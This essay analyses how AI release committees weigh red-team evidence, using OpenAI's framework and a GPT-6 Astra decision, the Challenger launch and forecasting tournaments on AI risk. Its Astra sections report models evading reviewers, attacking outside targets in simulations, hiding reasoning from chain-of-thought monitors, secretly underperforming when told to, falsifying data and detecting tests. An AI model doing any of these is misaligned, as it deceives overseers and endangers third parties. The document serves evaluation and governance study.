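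A small trial at Anthropic shows how to make a null result more informative. Twenty-four novices, in three groups of eight, planned how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group. With groups this small, that comparison alone would mean little. But the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both, so the trial could detect help from AI, and the jailbreak had evidently made the model less useful. Anthropic cautioned against assuming the same about other jailbreaks.

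A red team can also make a model sound safe by comparing it with the previous one. If a model is followed by five others, each 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, no single step looks dramatic, but the last model is about 2.5 times as helpful as the first. In Anthropic's planning trial, the increase over using the internet alone was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.53 times with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4's result is only 1.65 times as high when compared with Sonnet 3.7's.

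In both 2025 decisions, however, comparisons with earlier models favoured caution. OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. Anthropic measured danger against the tools available in 2023, a baseline that does not change with each release, and warned that gradual change could have a "frog-boiling" effect. When considering ASL-4, the next level up, Anthropic did compare the new model with a recent one. An expert found Claude Opus 4 about as capable in that area as an unguarded version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far below the ASL-4 threshold, and Anthropic took this as reassurance.

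### Stories, rates and wording

Experts' accounts seem to have carried more weight than test scores in both decisions. This would fit research finding that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics, but only under some conditions. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or an issue involving their health or themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, did not involve health or affected other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, reports that Freling and co-author Saini interpret this as a sign that people tend to rely on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable.

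A biological weapon is a severe threat to health, so anecdotes should have an advantage when a committee discusses one. But members may think of the victims as other people, and anyone who reviews such risks every few months might stop feeling much about them. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't give a clear prediction for a release committee. It might explain the difference from GPT-4o, since an overly flattering chatbot probably seemed like a mild threat and the statistics carried more weight. That explanation comes after the fact, though, and the companies' different rules explain the difference at least as well.

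Anecdotes can also favour release. A story about a skilled red-teamer who spent 50 hours on a jailbreak and got only vague answers is as vivid as a story about a red-teamer who succeeded.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on framing. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, 78% chose the gamble.

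People in this experiment took more risks to avoid a sure loss. Describing a release in terms of losses therefore doesn't necessarily make a committee cautious. If members see delay as a certain loss of customers to a rival, releasing the model becomes the gamble that might avoid that loss.

A simpler kind of framing describes the same result as a success rate or a failure rate. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Both doctors and other participants found surgery more attractive when told the chances of living than when told the chances of dying. Expertise may not protect a release committee from this effect either.

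Anthropic reported that its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 automated test attacks. It could also have reported that about 30 got through, which sounds worse but could lead readers to ask a useful question about what those 30 had in common.

A red team can also choose between relative and absolute numbers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices without it. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high, or a gain of 12 percentage points. Novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. A red team could honestly use any of these descriptions.

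### The Challenger launch

A list of failures can even strengthen the case for release, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA officials and engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, discussed whether the next morning would be too cold to launch. The engineers recommended waiting because they worried that the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints would not work properly in the cold.

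The group looked at the seven earlier flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. Damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation to wait. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The discussion had left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above.

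| Temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

Every cold flight had suffered damage, compared with about one in six of the warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), a fuller analysis, estimated that the joints had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, the temperature at the launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

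The burden of proof made things worse. Engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that people at the meeting expected the engineers to prove launching was unsafe, which is the opposite of Anthropic's rule.

A red-team finding also needs a denominator, a count of all the attempts or cases in which the failure could have occurred. OpenAI's 16 serious submissions were about 9% of the 179 it received, but red-teamers submit what they consider worth reporting, so these figures don't show how often an attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's seven attacks are also hard to interpret. Its testers could see OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitors, which ordinary attackers can't, so they probably found flaws faster.

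The right denominator also depends on the danger. Four successes among 339 people is a rate of 1.2%, and the rate among everyone who took part must be lower still. But if one of the four publishes the method, everyone else can copy it. Anthropic recognised this and estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. This estimate sounds much less reassuring than the 1.2% rate, and it is a far better measure of the risk.

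### A laboratory trial that found no difference

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) added a larger study to the arguments a committee could hear. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

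4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A committee member who wants to release a model could fairly say that a large randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI. Another member could reply that people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis that was not part of their original plan, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

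The main result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose a committee member thinks it equally likely that AI triples the odds or makes no difference. A non-significant result would occur about 27% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so it should lower the member's probability of a tripling from 50% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.95), or about 22%. If the two possibilities are instead a doubling and no difference, the same calculation lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

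The top of the range, 2.62, is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but this does not establish that Claude Opus 4 never needed ASL-3, because the limit applied to the quality of a written plan, whereas Hong and colleagues measured success in a laboratory. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill at using them keep improving. By late 2026, the models in their trial were more than a year old.

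No published study has measured how the framing of red-team findings affects a release committee. The two decisions of 2025 can't show the effect either, because each company made one decision with one version of the evidence, and Anthropic had settled much of its answer beforehand. An experimenter could give mock committees the same findings as a list of failures, as rates with denominators, or as problems already fixed, and compare their decisions. Detecting an increase in approvals from 50% to 65% would take about 170 committees for each version.

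## OpenAI's release rules and the GPT-6 Astra decision

Before a release committee meets, the company's written rules can fix many of the arguments it will hear, because they determine which reports the members receive and which questions those reports cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains such rules and defines the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI applied the framework in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model.

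### What the advisers must read

The framework covers *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An objection about anything else has no obvious place in the process. For example, the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could not have used the process, because flattery is not one of the tracked abilities.

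Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and compile a *Capabilities Report* for the Safety Advisory Group. The report contains the results and anything that should affect how the group interprets them. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

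A *Safeguards Report* covers the protections that a dangerous model needs. It should identify each way the planned release could lead to severe harm, match it to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and assess the remaining risk. It should also mention notable limitations in this information. The advisers can then do one of three things:

- say that they are confident the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment
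- ask for more tests of the safeguards
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or different conditions for the release.

Even the last of these leaves a path to release. OpenAI adds that the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided that they still reduce the danger. This is reasonable, since nobody benefits from a month's delay if a day's work would solve the problem. But it means that an adviser who wants a long delay must prove both that the danger is real and that no narrower fix would work. An adviser can name a targeted fix for a hole they have found in a filter, but not for the many more they suspect are undiscovered.

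The framework brings some arguments to the advisers automatically, while others depend on somebody asking for them.

| Provision | What it adds to the argument pool | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Evidence of dangerous abilities, or of their absence | Every covered deployment |
| Safeguards Report | Ways harm could happen, evidence for the safeguards, remaining risk | When a model needs safeguards |
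| Baseline risk | Comparable models that other companies already offer | Every judgement about safeguards |
| Deep dives | Findings from red teams, laboratory studies and outside evaluators | If the advisers want more evidence |
| Independent opinions | Outside experts' views of the evidence | If the advisers ask for them |
| Employee concerns | Possible violations of the framework, or problems with how OpenAI applies it | If an employee raises one |

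The advisers therefore always have to consider rivals' products, which are usually a reason to release, but they don't have to consider an outside expert's doubts. The Safeguards Report partly makes up for this because it has to include the remaining risk. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisers' recommendation, which should help them notice mistakes. But OpenAI does not promise that a concern will reach the advisers before they make their recommendation.

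The framework also doesn't name the people who write the two reports, and in 2026 their identity was disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

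If the biology and cybersecurity specialists no longer discuss models with each other regularly, they will have shared less of what they know when the Safety Advisory Group meets. According to persuasive arguments theory, the group's discussion could then shift members' views further, in whichever direction the unshared arguments favor.

### Rivals' models as an argument for release

The argument for considering rivals' models is based on *marginal risk*, the danger that one more release would add to what already exists. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, 30% of the time with one company's model, and 32% of the time if they can also use a second company's. The second company's release adds two percentage points, which is the right figure for its decision if the first model will stay on the market whatever happens.

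But the first company can make the same argument about the second. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds only two points, although the two together add 22. Small increases can also add up across companies, as they can across one company's successive models.

OpenAI's rules allow it to use this argument to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, and judges that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

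Two companies that both followed these conditions could not lead each other to weaken their protections, since each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. A third company with no such rule could still keep lowering its protections, and the other two could then lower theirs almost as far.

These conditions apply when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards it requires. The advisers also consider the baseline risk when they judge whether a particular model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's model could therefore help decide a close case without anyone outside the company finding out. OpenAI mentioned no rival's model in its four announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 3. This suggests that it did not formally lower its requirements, but the advisers may still have discussed rival models.

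### Who advises and who decides

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or their designee) appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

The group's recommendation can therefore differ from what most of its members think. In the formula for unequal influence, the chair could hold all the influence, so a discussion that changed the views of every member except the chair would then not change the recommendation. Experiments on groups that had to reach a consensus are a poor guide to this group, except as evidence about how arguments might change the chair's view.

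Leadership then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, since the appendix specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership and can review or reverse its decisions and demand reports.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to overrule the advisers. The strongest reason to keep that power is that the advisers assess only severe harm, so someone else has to weigh the benefits of a release and answer for the result. Leadership can also use the power to refuse a release that the advisers recommended. OpenAI could instead let leadership reject a recommendation to deploy but not a finding that the safeguards are insufficient.

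That change would achieve less if leadership still chose the advisers every year. An adviser who expects to be replaced after an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften the finding, even if nobody can formally overrule it. No public evidence suggests that this has happened at OpenAI.

The appendix was still current in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company meets its legal obligations, referred readers to it for details of how OpenAI governs deployments. The framework allows outside experts to give the Safety Advisory Group their opinions but still does not require this.

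### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened its security.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and committed to letting government agencies and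 selected safety organisations test the model's abilities.

By August 18, OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold, and much other work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the new monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

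Four days later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* explained that the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system.

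The same announcement contained the finding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the wording that allows the advisers to recommend deployment. Outsiders therefore learned of the Critical classification and the finding on safeguards on the same day, two days before OpenAI released the model. This left them very little time to argue about the safeguards once they knew the final classification.

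OpenAI released a restricted version to the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would initially get the most advanced cyber abilities, and that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave up potential sales by setting these limits, since Fortune (2026) reported that it considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

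None of the four announcements mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, and all attribute the findings to "we". When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a year earlier, it at least disclosed what the group recommended.

### A rule with a missing standard

The 2025 framework directs OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025 but expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

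OpenAI does not appear to have published the update before it released Astra. On August 18, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described a new version as in preparation. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require during training.

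Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. It described many new controls in August and paused the work that did not meet them. The company complied if those controls were the missing standard, but not if the standard had to be in the framework before development could continue, because some work on Astra went on throughout. The first interpretation is fairly natural, since the purpose of the rule is to have adequate protections, regardless of which document describes them.

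The timing still matters for the argument pool. A standard written in 2025 would have given the advisers a fixed test to apply to Astra. The people who wrote the standard in August 2026 already knew what the model could do, which protections were nearly ready and how much each week of delay cost. They probably understood what was needed better than anyone did in 2025, but they also had more reason to choose a standard Astra could meet.

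### What the tests found

Besides warning about Astra's abilities, OpenAI compared its behaviour with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran several of these tests without its usual safeguards and chose situations likely to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe normal use. The *chain of thought* in the last row is the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

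| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or restriction in an office task | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
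| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, in the same simulation | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Followed instructions about how to word its chain of thought, at moderate lengths | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first six rows favour Astra, often by a wide margin. The last two rows are reasons to trust those results less. A model that recognises a possible test may behave better than it otherwise would, and a model that can control its chain of thought could hide its reasons from anyone monitoring that chain of thought.

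A model that fails in none of 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card on September 9, six days after the release, saying that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute did see Astra overstep when it gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the Institute could not tell whether Astra would attack real targets.

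OpenAI's rules for scoring tests sometimes favoured caution. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% that would suggest a High level of biological ability. But it had refused 16 of the questions, and OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in case the model knew the answer and withheld it. This raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

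This method catches open refusals but not deliberate wrong answers. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly, its monitors often failed to notice, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Underperformance could not have made Astra's cyber rating too low, because that rating was already Critical, the highest level. It matters more for the other two categories, since OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. The framework's remedy is to test in a way that overcomes deliberate underperformance, or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI reported no evidence that Astra had secretly underperformed without being instructed to.

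### Counting the arguments

On the day of the release, OpenAI published the *Safety overview* (2026), a list of the seven points it considered most important to know about Astra's safety. This is the closest public equivalent to a list of the arguments behind the decision, so one can try the simple sum from persuasive arguments theory on it.

Five of the points compare Astra directly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Four are in Astra's favour: it resists jailbreaks better, is better aligned with what people want from it, behaves more responsibly in browsers and workplaces, and responds more safely in high-risk conversations. The fifth is against Astra, because its *monitorability*, meaning how well others can detect its misbehaviour, has decreased. The other two points describe Astra's cyber abilities and the new monitoring without comparing the models.

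If each comparison has a weight of 1, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 in favour of Astra. The objection would have to weigh more than four times as much as each other comparison to reverse the result.

But the total depends on how the writer divides the evidence. The four favourable points overlap, and a different writer might reduce them to two, that Astra is harder to misuse and that it oversteps its instructions less often. That writer might also split the point about monitorability into at least four findings: Astra controls its chain of thought better, includes less incriminating information in it, can underperform without detection when told to, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The same evidence would then total 2 − 4 = −2.

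Adding the points up also ignores how one affects another. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. Astra may have had fewer flags because it misbehaved less or because its reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases, that model's 73 flags would represent about 81 cases. Astra's 34 flags would also represent about 81 cases if the monitor caught only 42% of them.

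OpenAI's other tests make it unlikely that the whole improvement is an illusion. For example, a model's actions show whether it attacked the decoy, and monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the objection about monitorability both counts against release and weakens part of the evidence for it. Proietti represents this kind of attack between arguments as a network.

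A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also leaves out how much damage each failure could do. The flags suggest that Astra misbehaves 47% as often as its predecessor, but the expected harm would still be higher if each failure did more than about 2.1 times as much damage. OpenAI had just classified Astra as able to break into well-protected systems without help, so its cyber incidents could plausibly be that much more damaging. Behaving better than GPT-5.6 Sol would not be enough to remove this danger, which the safeguards and restricted access are meant to reduce.

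The overview leaves out findings on both sides. It omits the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, which are in the system card, and the results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned against finding this reassuring because it had only three days for testing and Astra often suspected that it was being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one setting.

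The count covers only OpenAI's public case. Its advisers should have received the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which were presumably longer and may have given the objections more or less space. The overview also doesn't show which arguments were new to whom. By September, everyone involved surely knew that Astra was dangerously good at hacking, so repeating this should have changed few minds. The monitorability results may have been newer to some of them. If so, persuasive arguments theory predicts that hearing about them moved those members toward caution, but any such shift was evidently too small to prevent the release.

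In the system card, OpenAI responds to the objection by accepting that monitorability has fallen substantially, but arguing that a model's good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is an additional one. The company was "confident in still deploying this model" because Astra respects restrictions more often than its predecessor. It also committed not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit it had not yet specified, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

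### Did the rules work?

Someone who thinks the rules worked can point out that OpenAI acted on August 7 without proof that Astra was Critical, and that it delayed parts of the model's development and release. It paid for large-scale monitoring, and it limited access to abilities it wanted to sell. It also published results that made its product look worse, including some from outsiders. A worrying result had consequences within a day, unlike the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

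The framework wasn't responsible for all of the delay. The two-week pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI would have had to respond to even without the framework. The four announcements don't give Astra's original planned release date, so the length of the delay can't be calculated from them.

A sceptic would reply that the party seeking release also assembled the arguments. OpenAI ran most of the tests, wrote the reports, appointed the advisers and made the final decision. It also controlled how long outsiders had with the model, and even an open-minded committee can't be influenced by an argument that nobody has had time to develop. The UK AI Security Institute did not finish its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra's work as an agent, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

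In November, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but this was too late for Astra.

Both accounts fit the public record, because they differ only about what would have happened if the evidence had been worse. The sceptic's account can be true even if everyone acted in good faith, since people who want to release a model, and have spent weeks building safeguards for it, will naturally think of more reasons why the safeguards are sufficient than why they aren't. But the people who built the safeguards also understand them best, and a pool of arguments assembled without them would lack many good ones on both sides.

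A record of past refusals would help choose between the accounts. Suppose 70% of the models that reach a final review have adequate safeguards, and the reviewers approve all of them. If they also approve 80% of the rest, an approval raises the probability that a model's safeguards are adequate from 70% to only about 74%. If they approve 20% of the rest, it raises the probability to 92%.

OpenAI has not published such a record. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could request delays to a release. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have good reasons to keep the details of a particular case private, such as an unfixed weakness in a model, but those reasons apply much less to a yearly count of how many releases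 it reviewed and how many it delayed or stopped.

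## Forecasters who exchanged arguments about AI risk

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which arguments persuaded its advisers. Forecasters are easier to study because they state their views as probabilities, which researchers can compare before and after a discussion. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, twice brought together people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Their views hardly changed. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that the two sides should have moved toward each other, as the split groups in Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments did, if each side knew good arguments that the other didn't.

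### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related threats. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons.

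The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so for distant questions it rewarded participants who accurately predicted the others' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written reasons, so participants had some incentive to persuade.

By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%, according to a summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the Institute. For human extinction, or a fall in population to below 5,000, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Institute noted in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few of even the most active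 participants changed their minds.

Taking part in the tournament required a lot of patience. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for feedback. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants may never have made some arguments properly. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote afterwards that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, so he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

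The superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later than the experts did, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gap between their forecasts. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, compared with about nine times without the assumption. Only about twenty experts answered.

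### Eight weeks with the other side's best arguments

The Institute then tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Twenty-two people took part during April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They read background material, debated on a forum, and had a one-on-one call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

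The main question was whether by 2100 AI would cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast of catastrophe, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast of catastrophe, after | 0.12% | 20% |
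| Range of forecasts, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in most economic work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the medians closed by about a fifth. That flatters the discussion, because nearly all of the movement came from the concerned side, where a small change in belief makes a large difference in points. A better scale for counting arguments is the log odds,

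$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because independent pieces of evidence add up on it, much as arguments do in the simple sum. The medians started at −6.91 and −1.10, a gap of 5.81, and ended at −6.72 and −1.39, a gap of 5.34. On this scale the gap closed by only 8%.

Arguments from the project don't account for all of that either. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, which does sound like a novel argument. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

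### Looking for questions that would close the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers were expected to change people's forecasts the most. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions and made forecasts on 33 of them.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would make the concerned participants less worried. Either answer should therefore bring the camps closer, but the gap between the median pair of opponents was expected to shrink by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

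Part of the reason is arithmetic. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is a positive answer to the crux, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1-P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Someone whose forecast is 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would move them to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. Very confident people have to expect that they will probably stay confident, so a small expected change isn't a sign of stubbornness.

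The two camps also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Forecasts of AI's economic effects over the next few years made surprisingly weak cruxes, even though people often argue about them.

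Whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative to both camps. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would infer that people they trusted had learned something surprising, though social comparison could also explain the result.

### What has happened to the forecasts since

These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, because the participants had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026. The Institute does not appear to have published new forecasts of catastrophe from the same 22 people, so it is unclear whether events since then have resolved the disagreement that remained after eight weeks of argument.

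Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters among those who underestimated progress most.

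The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and accuracy had no detectable correlation with views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the experts were also right about the danger. A forecaster who misjudged how soon AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

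A newer panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a better idea of whether people change their minds as events unfold. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, in nine months without an organised debate.

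Events are the obvious explanation for the change in panelists' answers, although panelists could also have met new arguments elsewhere. The change was small for most of them, and 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. These answers were also about importance rather than danger, on which disagreement had been widest.

The panel's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The old division between experts and superforecasters evidently doesn't extend to every kind of harm, since superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic about a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put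 the chance at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

People can treat a release decision as evidence of what a model can do. Some panelists who expected governments to soon restrict a model took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived.

### Familiar, weak or filtered

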